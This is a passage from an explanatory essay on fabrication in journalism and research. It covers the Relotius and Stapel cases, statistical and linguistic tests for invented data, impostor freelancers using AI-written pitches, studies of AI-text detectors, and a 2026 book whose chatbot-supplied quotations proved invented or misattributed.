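The section's editors also decided in advance what kind of characters they wanted, and Relotius, like Glass, could invent exactly what his editors asked for. Before "Jaeger's Border", Geyer wrote to both reporters that they needed a woman with a child, ideally from an utterly wretched country, and a man who had of course voted for Trump and was looking forward to the migrants' arrival. "If you find the right people," he added, it would be the story of the year. Some staff told the commission that such detailed emails were unusual.

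Editors were also less likely to question a story that confirmed what they already believed. Geyer praised the Fergus Falls article, saying it finally made clear what was going on in America. Alexander Clarkson, who studies the German media at King's College London, told CJR that magazines that make complex events accessible to a mass audience tend to cut structural material and keep personal and emotional details. Fichtner admitted that an editor who receives such a text is pleased with it and does not first ask whether it is true.

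A colleague told the commission that Relotius would probably have had a harder time in the section without his prizes. Jurors told Schuler that checking facts was the magazine's job. So the magazine's reputation helped him win prizes that raised his standing there, although no juror had checked whether the stories were true.

It is less clear how many people had doubts at the time. Christian Krug, then editor of the magazine *Stern*, wrote after the scandal that several jurors for the Nannen Prize had questioned whether events had happened as Relotius described them. Brinkbäumer, who was also on the jury, remembered only criticism of language and structure. The head of the associated journalism school largely agreed with Brinkbäumer, and Krug then qualified his account. People who now know that the stories were false may remember a complaint about style as a suspicion of fraud.

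A story's seeming too perfect would also be a poor test for fabrication, because honest writers choose their best scenes and leave out the rest. The commission describes another *Spiegel* reporter's search for a German who was said to live as a tribal chief in the Amazon. In the article, the reporter meets him by chance in a shopping centre at the end of the journey. That meeting was real, but they had already met by chance on the first day, and the reporter left that out because it would have spoiled the plot. An editor would have been right to question the ending, even though the reporter hadn't invented it.

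A long run of perfect stories is stronger evidence of fabrication than any single one. A reporter may well find one extraordinary witness, but luck becomes a weaker explanation with each further find. The commission asked experienced reporters whether so many such stories from such a young colleague had surprised them. Most replied that they had thought he was better than they were, or that he always seemed to be lucky.

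### Whether checking every scene is worth the cost

A magazine could reply that fabrication is too rare to justify checking every scene. Der Spiegel's commission found only one other proven fabricator, who had written 43 texts for the magazine and its website and seriously falsified two of them. A full check of an article as long as the one on Fergus Falls could take nearly 60 hours at the rate *Discover* allowed its checkers for long features. Almost all of this work would go toward confirming that honest reporters had been where they said they were. Some scenes would still be impossible to check, and calls could endanger a source in a war zone.

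This is a good argument against checking everything, though the commission had not followed up every tip and counted only the cases it could prove. It is a much weaker argument against phoning one or two of the main people in each long feature, and it doesn't excuse ignoring complaints. Fabrication may be very rare among all articles, but it must be far more common among those about which a reader has sent a detailed list of errors. In 2015, the reader had already done much of the checking.

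The commission itself proposed checking a few articles thoroughly without letting anyone know which. Each Wednesday, an app would pick a random page of the coming issue. Checkers would then ask whoever wrote the story on that page for notes, photographs, recordings and contact details, including those of any interpreter or driver. If an issue had 130 pages and each feature filled five, a feature would have about a 4 percent chance of selection. A writer would have about a 54 percent chance of being checked at least once after 20 features, and about a 79 percent chance after 40.

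A weekly check of this kind takes little effort and should deter a writer who fabricates often. It would do less to stop someone who invents a single scene in a whole career. It also relies on contact details that the author supplies. Glass faked such details, and according to CJR, Relotius set up false email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources.

### What the magazine changed

By the time the commission reported in May 2019, specialist checkers had taken over reviewing the Society section's articles. The section's previous checker had left at his own request. Geyer and Fichtner gave up the posts they held or were about to take but stayed at the magazine in other roles.

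Most of the report's other reforms were proposals. The commission recommended that reporters photograph their main characters, prove they had visited the places they described, and keep their records for at least two years. Interviews would need either the subject's approval of the text or an audio recording. Stories would have to pass the thorough check before the magazine entered them for major prizes, and section heads or checkers would handle complaints instead of the author. The commission also wanted to exempt one random article a week from checking, so that reporters would work as if nobody would catch their mistakes.

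Three years after the scandal, Fehrle reported that the magazine had adopted stricter rules for research and documentation. It had also set up an ombudsman's office, where the head of the legal department, a checker and the head of news follow up tips from readers and staff. She does not mention the random checks. In her view, such a case is "actually no longer possible" if people follow the rules, though she concedes that a pessimist might say only that faking has become much harder. She helped to draft the proposals, so her assessment is not independent. The pessimist's version seems closer to the truth, since the old rules also required checks that nobody carried out.

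## Diederik Stapel and fraudulent research papers

Diederik Stapel was a professor of social psychology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and, from 2010, the dean of his faculty. Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* (2011) lists some of the findings that made him well known, including that wine glasses improve people's table manners and that messy surroundings encourage discrimination. Tilburg suspended him in September 2011, and investigators later confirmed fraud in 55 of his publications. He mostly made up numbers, unlike Glass, Blair and Relotius, who made up scenes and quotations.

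Stapel started with small changes to real data. In *How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud*, Neuroskeptic quotes Stapel's memoir, where he describes sitting alone in his office at the University of Groningen and changing "an unexpected 2 into a 4", then a 3 into a 5. He undid the changes, made them again and reran the analysis, which now gave the result he had hoped for. This was falsification under the Office of Research Integrity's definition.

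By his Tilburg years, Stapel was fabricating whole studies. He would help a student or colleague design an experiment, usually to test the collaborator's hypothesis, and then claim to have run it himself or with an assistant nobody knew. He gave the collaborator a processed data file, often entirely invented, which they analysed in good faith. Most regarded this as a favour, according to Times Higher Education. When one student kept asking for the raw data, Stapel accused the student of questioning his abilities as a professor. Checking a finished paper against its data file would have shown that the two matched, just as Glass's articles matched his notes.

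Stapel also took care to make his results believable. In an interview quoted in Scientific American's *The continuum between outright fraud and "sloppy science"*, he said he read the literature closely to find the next step everybody was waiting for, and never proposed "an experiment to show that the earth is flat". A reviewer who judged his findings by what the field already knew would have had little reason to object.

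### Who exposed him

In spring 2010 a graduate student noticed anomalies in three experiments that Stapel had run for him. When he asked for the raw data, Stapel said he no longer had it. The student told a young professor, whose role is described in Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*. The professor began attending Stapel's lab meetings and never saw a study fail. In his experience, even the best researchers' studies fail about half the time. At that rate, the chance of ten independent studies all succeeding is about one in a thousand.

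To get a closer look at Stapel's data, the professor proposed a joint project on whether reminders of the financial crisis make people more generous. Stapel soon reported that the studies had worked, but the professor found inconsistencies in the data. A senior colleague in the United States told him he didn't need to feel obliged to report them.

A second graduate student then examined data sets that Stapel had supplied to students and postdocs over several years. She found many anomalies, including two nearly identical rows in one file, as if he had copied and pasted one of them. A row usually holds one participant's answers, and two people seldom answer a long series of questions the same way.

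The students worried that the head of department, Marcel Zeelenberg, would defend his friend Stapel. They waited to tell him until a conference in London in late summer 2011, where he couldn't go straight to Stapel. They convinced him over a long evening, and he confronted Stapel that weekend. Stapel denied everything. He had said that he collected some of his data in schools through private contacts, but when Tilburg's rector asked for those contacts, he admitted that the schools did not exist. As with Glass's conference in Bethesda, questions about a place exposed the fabrication.

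### What the committees said about reviewers and journals

Three universities where Stapel had worked each set up a committee: Tilburg under Willem Levelt, Groningen under Ed Noort and the University of Amsterdam under Pieter Drenth. Their joint final report, *Flawed Science*, appeared in November 2012. Besides the 55 fraudulent publications, it identified 11 older ones with signs of fraud and ten doctoral theses tainted by Stapel's data, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). Univers' *Levelt* (2012) adds that the committees found no co-author or PhD student directly involved in the fraud, though they faulted people at Tilburg for receiving his work so uncritically.

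In a letter defending the report, Levelt (2013) and the other two chairs pointed out that 70 co-authors, many journal reviewers, and the examining committees of 18 PhD students had handled the 137 publications the chairs had examined. These people had noticed "virtually nothing of all the impossibilities, peculiarities and sloppiness" that the report described.

Some colleagues noticed that the data were unusually good, but they called them "too good to be true" as a compliment, Times Higher Education reports. People who failed to replicate a result blamed their own lack of Stapel's skill. Relotius's colleagues explained his perfect stories in much the same way. According to Scientific American, the journals did not question the missing details about where the data came from. Asking would have taken an editor almost no effort, and Stapel would have had to name a school that someone could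 have telephoned.

The committees also blamed verification bias, their term for procedures that suppress negative results and so tend to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Error Statistics' *some statistical dirty laundry* (2013) reproduces their examples. A researcher repeats a failed experiment with small changes until it works and reports only the last attempt, or drops the one condition out of three that did not fit. Some interviewees defended such practices by saying that everyone they knew did the same. If honest researchers also left out their failures, their papers would have looked nearly as tidy as Stapel's, which may help to explain why nobody caught him sooner.

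Many social psychologists resented the report. BioEdge records that the executive committee of their European association called the report's conclusions "slanderous". Wolfgang Stroebe, a social psychologist, replied in Univers' *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"* that the investigating committees suffered from hindsight bias, because they already knew that most of the work was fraudulent, while the reviewers had been reading papers by a star with an unblemished reputation.

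He is right that reviewers could not be expected to suspect fraud. But the chairs complained mostly about carelessness visible in the published papers, which a reviewer should catch whoever the author is. They also conceded that social psychology was probably not unique, since their task had not included comparing it with other sciences.

### The language of Stapel's papers

Markowitz and Hancock (2014), in *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, compared 24 of Stapel's fraudulent papers with 25 of his genuine ones. They used only papers in English with Stapel as first author, because he had often let collaborators write up his invented data. A program sorted the words into categories, and the researchers used the same log-likelihood statistic that Smith used for Glass to compare the totals, but with a stricter threshold of 10.83.

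| Category | Fraudulent, per 10,000 words | Genuine, per 10,000 words | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods ("procedure", "pattern") | 48 | 30 | 74.68 |
| Emotion ("mood", "affective") | 15 | 7 | 54.22 |
| Certainty ("explicit", "precise") | 49 | 34 | 51.13 |
| Adjectives | 973 | 1,018 | 18.65 |
| Investigation ("research", "assess") | 78 | 67 | 16.38 |
| Amplifiers ("extreme", "profoundly") | 70 | 59 | 16.24 |
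| Diminishers ("somewhat", "merely") | 12 | 16 | 13.21 |
| Negations | 80 | 85 | 2.99 |

Markowitz and Hancock conclude that Stapel overused scientific language when he had no real study to describe, and that he promoted the invented results more strongly. They interpret the shortage of adjectives as a lack of detail, as reality monitoring would predict. The fraudulent papers also had fewer authors, perhaps because a small group is easier to deceive, but the difference (an average of 2.00 compared with 2.28) only just reached statistical significance. The numbers of references and experiments did not differ significantly.

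Some of these results conflict with the journalists' cases. Glass and Blair used more softening words such as "almost" when inventing material, but Stapel used fewer. Glass's fabrications had more negations, while Stapel's had slightly fewer, though Stapel's difference could easily be due to chance.

The adjective gap is also smaller than the raw count implies. Markowitz and Hancock write that the fraudulent papers contained nearly 3,000 fewer adjectives than the genuine ones, but the genuine set is almost 20,000 words longer. At equal length, the gap would be about 770 adjectives, or about 32 in a 7,000-word paper.

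The "certainty" result may partly reflect Stapel's topics. The category, which the researchers renamed from the software's "Detailed", includes the word "explicit". Social psychologists use "explicit" as a technical term, the opposite of "implicit", and it appears in the titles of at least two of Stapel's retracted papers. Several of his other retracted papers are about mood, which would raise the count of emotion words. The researchers compared abstracts and keywords to check for differences in topic and found no significant difference, but a comparison of 49 short texts could easily miss one.

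The two sets were also drawn from different periods, although Markowitz and Hancock maintain that fraud was the only other difference between them. The earliest publication in which the committees confirmed fraud dates from 2004, while the genuine papers could come from any point in Stapel's career. The researchers also pooled each set into a single file, so their test treats every word as independent, as Smith's did.

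Markowitz and Hancock tested whether a statistical model could classify individual papers by Stapel. They fitted the model to 48 of the 49 papers in their sample, used it to classify the remaining one, and repeated this for each paper. The model was right 71.4 percent of the time. It correctly identified 17 of the 24 fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 7 of the 25 genuine ones (28 percent). Markowitz and Hancock advised against using it to look for fraud because of these errors and because it might not work on papers by other authors.

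### Obfuscation in 253 retracted papers

Markowitz and Hancock's next study, *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (2015), covered 253 papers, mostly biomedical, that journals had retracted for data fraud. They matched each with an unretracted paper from the same journal and, where possible, the same year and subject. A third group consisted of 62 papers retracted for other reasons, such as ethics violations or authorship disputes.

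They expected fraudulent authors to write obscurely so that their work would be harder to check, as studies of company reports had suggested. Their obfuscation index combines five measures. Three of them raise a paper's score:

- words about causes, such as "depend" and "induce"
- jargon, which they defined as the share of words missing from the software's dictionary of common English
- abstraction, which increases as articles ("a", "the"), prepositions and words such as "more" become rarer

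The other two measures, positive words such as "support" and a standard readability score based on word and sentence length, lower the total. Each measure is standardised, meaning it is expressed as a distance from the average paper in units of the usual variation, so that the five can be added and subtracted.

The fraudulent papers averaged 1.17 on the index and the unretracted ones −0.46. Papers retracted for other reasons averaged −0.86, which suggests that the fraudulent papers' high scores were not simply due to retracted papers being badly written. The published statistics imply a *d* of about 0.44 between fraudulent and unretracted papers. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for deception cues, the index could classify at most 59 percent of these papers correctly. David Markowitz told ScienceAlert that the fraudulent papers had about 60 more jargon words each, in papers averaging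 around 4,000 words.

A model using the five measures classified 57.2 percent of the papers correctly, only slightly better than Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges. It flagged 153 of the fraudulent papers (60.5 percent) but also 117 of the unretracted ones (46 percent). Markowitz and Hancock call this false-positive rate "especially problematic" and consider the model unfit for detecting fraud. They also cite an estimate that journals retract about 0.007 percent of papers for fraud or suspected fraud. Even if the true rate of fraud were 100 times higher, more than 99 percent of the flagged papers would not be fraudulent.

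The index probably does not measure an attempt to hide anything. Jargon and abstraction are strongly correlated (0.70), so the index partly counts the same thing twice. The first author worked in Asia for 79 of the fraudulent papers but 42 of the unretracted ones, and writers whose first language has no articles tend to leave out "a" and "the". The researchers found no significant variation by continent in the gap between fraudulent and unretracted papers, but that does not show how much of the gap would remain after allowing for where the authors worked.

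Fraudulent papers also had about 3.5 more references on average, and papers with higher obfuscation scores tended to cite more. Markowitz and Hancock think this was strategic, since references are laborious to check, but it could equally reflect how particular authors write. Stapel's fraudulent papers scored higher on the obfuscation index than his genuine ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

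### Tests on the numbers

The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Nick Brown, who translated Stapel's memoir, devised it with James Heathers. Suppose 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports an average of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives an average of 3.46 after rounding, and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so no set of 28 answers can average 3.47.

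With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a randomly invented average would fail the test 72 percent of the time. The test weakens as the sample grows, and with 100 or more people every ending is possible. A failure proves that something in the paper is wrong, but the cause may be innocent. For example, 3.47 would be a correct average if 30 people had answered, their scores added up to 104, and the author had misreported the sample size as 28.

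GRIM would probably have missed most of Stapel's later fabrications. He invented the individual answers, and his collaborators' software then calculated real averages from them. The test is better at catching someone who makes up the averages directly.

Another kind of test checks for data that are too regular. Simonsohn (2014), in *Fake Data*, notes that Stapel and two other psychologists, Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna, faked data in different ways, but all produced results with too little noise. Averages and standard deviations both vary by chance between groups of participants. Suppose three groups of 15 people come from a population with a standard deviation of 2.5. The groups' own standard deviations will typically differ from that figure by about half a point, so values of 2.49, 2.50 and 2.51 would be very surprising. An investigator can simulate the three groups thousands of times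 and count how often their standard deviations are this close, which here would be about once in 2,000 simulations.

The University of Amsterdam relied on a similar argument in 2014 in the case of the psychologist Jens Förster, who denied manipulating data. In a decision quoted in a reader's comment on Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites "unavoidable" conclusion of data manipulation* (2014), the university concluded that his control groups' scores varied too little for sloppy science to explain. But such regularity does not always prove fabrication. Simonsohn points out that Gregor Mendel's pea data have just as little noise, yet there is reasonable doubt that Mendel faked them. Someone who counted doubtful peas in favour of the expected ratio might have produced the same pattern without inventing data.

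A test for excess success applies the young Tilburg professor's reasoning to published papers. If an article reports five experiments, each with a 60 percent chance of a significant result, all five should succeed only about 8 percent of the time. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* applied the test to 18 articles and treated a probability below 10 percent as suspicious. Fifteen fell below that threshold.

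Authors who leave out failed experiments, or a journal that prefers articles without any, would produce the same result, so it does not show that 15 of the 18 contained invented data. If used to detect fabrication, this test would have a very high false-alarm rate in any field where verification bias is common. The duplicated rows in Stapel's file were much stronger evidence because selective reporting does not create duplicate rows.

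### Why peer review misses invented data

A paper with invented data can still have sound methods, analysis and reasoning, which are what reviewers judge. Stapel's designs followed from earlier research, and his collaborators ran ordinary analyses on the data files he gave them. Reviewers seldom see such files. They see averages and test results, and two identical rows among 60 participants hardly change an average. They also see one paper at a time, but Stapel's run of successes was obvious only to someone who followed his work for months.

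The idea that reviewers should catch fraud is fairly recent. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* dates its first major signs to the late 1980s, when American scientists facing intervention by Congress presented peer review as a safeguard. Critics disputed that claim from the start, and later cases support them. The anaesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii invented data in more than 160 papers over two decades, and statistical inconsistencies in his results went unnoticed for years, according to *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research*. His results affected guidelines on anti-nausea drugs worldwide.

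Journals could require authors to submit their raw data, which would at least remove the common excuse that the data were lost. Smeesters blamed a computer crash and a laboratory move for the loss of his, but The Psychologist reports that the inquiry into his work doubted this explanation. However, researchers can't release confidential data without the participants' consent.

But access to the data is not enough if nobody examines it. Stapel's collaborators had his files for years, and most of them noticed nothing. The two students found the anomalies because they were already suspicious and went looking. A more careful forger could have a computer generate answers with realistic noise, which would pass both GRIM and the tests for regularity. The psychologist Daniël Lakens told the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that showing reviewers the raw data would not expose fraud, and that exposing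 it would take consistent replication. Even replication would not have been enough in Stapel's case, as long as people who couldn't reproduce his results blamed themselves.

As a more direct remedy, the Tilburg committee's interim report proposed that PhD students have at least two supervisors and collect their own data. Collecting the data themselves would let students confirm that the participants exist.

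## Articles by "Margaux Blanchard", an invented freelance writer, 2025

In 2025, several editors bought articles from a writer who apparently did not exist. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, found work under the name Margaux Blanchard at six or more British and American outlets, including *Wired*, Business Insider, the magazine *Index on Censorship*, the Californian news site SFGate and two small British titles, *Cone* and Naked Politics. There was no trace online of many of the people quoted in the articles, or of a journalist called Margaux Blanchard.

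Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the name. If the sources did not exist, that person knew the interviews had never happened, so this was fabrication even if a language model wrote every word.

### The article on Minecraft weddings

*Wired*'s management later wrote that the pitch, on "the rise of hyper-niche internet weddings", had a quirky subculture, good pictures and a larger point about love and community. "You couldn't make a better Wired pitch if you built it in a lab," they wrote in the post, which is quoted in Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. An editor commissioned the piece, and the writer answered editing notes promptly and pleasantly. *Wired* published it in May 2025, and Mashable and Fast Company followed it up.

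The *Wired* article described couples who had married inside online games such as Minecraft. One of its sources was "Jessica Hu, 34, an ordained officiant based in Chicago", who had supposedly made her name conducting ceremonies on streaming and chat platforms. Her name, age, job and city could all be checked, and someone known for working online should have been easy to find there, but Tobitt found no such officiant. *Wired* generally gives a new contributor's story a fact-check and a second edit by a senior editor, but this story got neither.

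The first sign of trouble came after publication, when the writer could not supply enough information for *Wired*'s payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI-text detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. The editors then checked the details more closely and wrote to the author again, and the head of the research desk checked further. About two weeks after publication, *Wired* replaced the article with a note that it "does not meet our editorial standards".

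The note gave other editors no reason to be wary of Blanchard, who was still pitching in August with links to earlier bylines. *Wired* explained what had happened only after Tobitt's report that month in Press Gazette, a trade publication. Business Insider had kept its two Blanchard essays online since April. It took them down two and a half hours after Press Gazette raised doubts about them.

### Pitches that other editors rejected

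Jacob Furedi, editor of Dispatch, a publication for long reported features, alerted Press Gazette after Blanchard offered him a story about "Gravemont", supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that was now a secretive training ground for death investigators. Furedi thought the pitch read like ChatGPT but was otherwise the "perfect Dispatch pitch". He could find nothing about the town online and asked how she had heard of it. She replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together from public records requests and conversations with former trainees. A secret training centre might be hard to find, but a real town would still be on maps. When Furedi asked to see the records requests, she ignored the question.

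An editor at another magazine asked Blanchard for a reporting plan and got replies that repeated the editor's own phrases. The editor turned the pitch down and, without intending it as a test, gave a hypothetical example of what the magazine had wanted. Blanchard then sent a plan that included an interview with the made-up example.

A third editor asked for samples of earlier work and received two scholarly papers with Blanchard's name on the first page. He noticed a different surname at the top of later pages, searched for the titles and found the real authors. He admitted that he might have fallen for the pitch if he had already seen her byline in well-known publications.

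Business Insider later removed 38 more first-person essays by other supposed authors. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* lists photographs taken from elsewhere on the internet and contradictions between essays by the same author. It is less certain that AI wrote the essays. The Daily Beast's detection software did not rate them as written word for word by AI. Business Insider had not determined whether AI was involved, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*.

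| Cue | Where the editors or reporters found it | What it was evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches that sounded like ChatGPT | Text | Who or what wrote them |
| Detector ratings of "probably human" | Text | Who or what wrote the article |
| "Nate Giovanni" has two daughters and a small son, then three months later two sons | Text, but only by comparing two essays | At least one essay is false |
| Missing payment details | Outside | The writer may be using a false name |
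| Scholarly papers by other people | Outside | The writer forged her credentials |
| No trace of Jessica Hu | Outside | The source probably does not exist |
| No trace of Gravemont | Outside | The place does not exist |
| A "family photo" that a London paper had already printed with another man's name | Outside | The author is not who he claims to be |

*Wired* investigated because of the payment problem, which concerned the writer rather than the story. An honest freelancer may use a pen name or have trouble with a foreign company's payment forms, so the problem could justify a closer look but not a retraction. As with Blair's restaurant receipt, the useful evidence came from paperwork unrelated to editing.

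### What an AI-text detector measures

An AI-text detector estimates how closely a passage resembles the output of language models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, GPTZero relies on perplexity, which is how surprising the word choices are, and on how much perplexity varies across the text. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low and even perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. The other two, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers, programs that learn to distinguish AI text from human text using many labelled examples. None of the three checks whether an officiant called Jessica Hu exists in Chicago.

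Epoch AI used 495 human passages published before ChatGPT existed. It also had three language models write passages of about 500 words. Each model first read five samples of an author's work and imitated that author, then wrote on the same topic from a basic prompt.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Basic AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
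| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. All three detectors did worst on imitated scientific writing, missing about a quarter or more of it. A detector with no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter estimate from a larger test, which ran detectors and general-purpose language models on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of the fully machine-written ones. Among 9,687 English texts that were reliably human, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result broadly agrees with Epoch AI's and with an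 earlier University of Chicago study. In that study, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found "essentially zero" errors of either kind for Pangram on medium-length and long passages, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*.

This is far better than any test for deception covered so far. If 10 of a publisher's 1,000 articles were entirely machine-written, a detector with a 97 percent hit rate and a 0.01 percent false-alarm rate would find nearly all of them and almost never flag a human-written article. About 99 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with about 2 percent for the text test of deception in the same example.

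Results are much less clear when people and machines share the work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests on abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after light editing by AI, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. Whether these count as false alarms depends on whether the editor is looking for any use of AI or only for invented findings, since a scientist may use a chatbot just to polish her English. After a further step meant to make machine-rewritten abstracts look human, fewer than 4 percent remained detectable. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram more resistant to such "humanizers", so success probably depends on the tool and the text.

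An editor's settings also affect how often a detector is wrong. Detectors give each text a score, and requiring a higher score before flagging a text reduces false alarms but increases misses, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the Chicago study. Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI use.

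The two "probably human" ratings at *Wired* have several possible explanations. The detectors, which *Wired* did not name, may have been poor. Someone may have edited the text or asked a chatbot to imitate the magazine's style. A person may also have written up a plot that a chatbot supplied. Desai and colleagues tested for this last possibility by asking who had the ideas in a text as well as who wrote the prose. On a small sample of stories that people had written from a machine's ideas, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98 percent of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30 percent of the time.

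### Why authorship does not settle truth

Even a perfect detector would have shown *Wired* only whether AI wrote the text, not whether the story was true. Glass invented his stories without AI. In June 2026, by contrast, *Science* published an accurate article on how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British journalist. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that an impostor had sent it, and that Pangram's analysis of the pitch and first draft indicated heavy use of AI. The impostor had interviewed real sources by email, but *Science* removed the article because of the false identity.

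Whether AI wrote an article is some evidence of whether its claims are true. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,000 newspaper articles through the AI detector Pangram, which labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as mixed. They found hallucinated claims in 41 percent of the articles labelled AI-generated, 8.2 times the rate for articles labelled human. Some of the researchers work for Pangram.

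Those figures imply a rate of about 5 percent for the human-labelled articles. If both rates held for the whole collection, then in every 1,000 articles, about 21 of the 52 labelled AI-generated would contain hallucinated claims, as would about 45 of the 909 labelled human. An editor who checked only the AI-generated group would often find hallucinated claims but would miss about two-thirds of the articles that contain them in these two groups. A detector can therefore help editors decide which articles to check first, as long as they also check the rest.

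### Later invented writers and experts

In April 2026, a nonprofit news site in Mississippi published an opinion column on the gig economy by another invented writer. The column "didn't seem out of the ordinary", its editor Kevin Edwards wrote in the Mississippi Free Press, until the author sent an invoice under a different name. Edwards then found that the author's social media links were dead and that the portrait was AI-generated. As at *Wired*, the other checks came only after a problem with the payment details, although Edwards could have made most of them before publication.

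Invented experts avoid this hurdle because nobody pays them for a quotation. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months, including in *Forbes*, *Vice* and *Glamour*. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no sign of her practice. All her profiles led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her after her details proved false.

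The reward in such cases is publicity. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) describes an earlier invented psychologist, Barbara Santini, whose profiles were connected with a sex-toy website. Google's ranking system favours sites associated with recognised expertise, so a company can gain from having its "expert" quoted in a newspaper. A former employee claimed that Santini was never available for a call. A reporter who insisted on calling could have discovered the problem without knowing any psychology.

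Searching for the writer's name would not have exposed the *Science* impostor, who posed as Caroline Williams, a real journalist with a good record. The scheme failed because editors at several magazines contacted the real Williams, who posted a public warning that an editor at *Science* saw in September. To confirm a writer's identity, an editor needs to reach the writer through an address or number that did not come with the pitch.

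### New checks and their cost to newcomers

Since these cases, some editors and journalists have become more careful about unfamiliar writers and sources. Sophia Epstein, then an editor at the technology magazine *Digital Frontier*, began asking writers' interviewees for identification. Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, now phones any expert she doesn't already know and trust. The Mississippi Free Press is recruiting through local networks and favouring Mississippi topics. The Toronto magazine *The Grind* delayed an issue in 2025 after commissioning several pieces its editors later suspected were AI-written. It now vets new writers, checks drafts earlier and uses detection software, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*.

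Undark, a digital science magazine, required people pitching stories to confirm that they had read its ban on AI-written text. Its editor, Tom Zeller Jr., writes in the Columbia Journalism Review that this "hasn't mattered". A phone call worked better, revealing that the person behind a polished pitch about the Vietnam War was a young woman, perhaps a child, who did not know the material in it.

Many of the new warning signs also apply to honest beginners, who may have no published work, little online presence and no contacts at the magazine. Edwards regrets having to treat new writers with suspicion. Brendan Maher, the features editor of *Nature*, hates that the problem "hurts junior people in this field", because he has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. Recruiting writers locally may keep out impostors, but it also makes it harder for good writers from elsewhere to get a first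 assignment.

Asking for previous bylines is a particularly unfair check. By August 2025, Blanchard had several, including one that *Wired* had already withdrawn, while a real newcomer might have none. Checking the story is fairer to beginners, because an honest writer can usually name a source the editor can call, however little she has published. But the editor should find the phone number independently, because some of *The Grind*'s writers supplied fake ones, as Glass had.

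## Quotations invented by AI in a book and two news articles, 2026

Whoever wrote as Margaux Blanchard must have known that the interviews had never happened. In 2026, a book and two news articles by real, well-established writers also contained quotations made up by a language model, but these writers apparently believed the quotations were genuine.

The book, *The Future of Truth*, is about AI's effects on truth. An imprint of BenBella Books published it in May. Its author, Steven Rosenbaum, runs the nonprofit Sustainable Media Center. He told *New York* magazine, in an interview that beSpacific excerpts, that he didn't use AI when he started writing in 2022, but later treated it as a "research partner" and asked it for quotations on particular subjects. He said the results were occasionally spectacular, often "serviceable" and sometimes "just staggeringly wrong", and that he kept thinking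 he would double-check everything. He disclosed in the acknowledgements that he had used the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a reporter found the first ones

Five days after the book came out, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at *The New York Times*, phoned Rosenbaum about an email Mullin had sent him. Rosenbaum recalls that the email asked for the source of a single quotation, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Because the researcher was unnamed, Mullin couldn't check the quotation with them and had to ask Rosenbaum. Rosenbaum writes that by the end of the afternoon Mullin was convinced he had a "smoking gun".

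Most of the other doubtful quotations had named speakers, whom the newspaper could ask directly. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes five quotations from four people.

| Speaker | What the newspaper found | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She "never said" the words about AI models that the book has her writing | Invented |
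| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist (two quotations) | Neither is in *How Emotions Are Made*, the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited | Invented |
| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | She said the words in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited | Misattributed |
| Lee McIntyre, who studies attacks on truth | The first part is accurate, but he had not said the second part verbatim | Partly invented |

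The newspaper found more than half a dozen such quotations in the sections it reviewed, and Rosenbaum later counted 26 in the whole book. Harbinger (2026) puts the number at about 20 in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the page for a podcast interview with Rosenbaum. The count of 26 may be higher because it includes misattributed quotations as well as invented ones.

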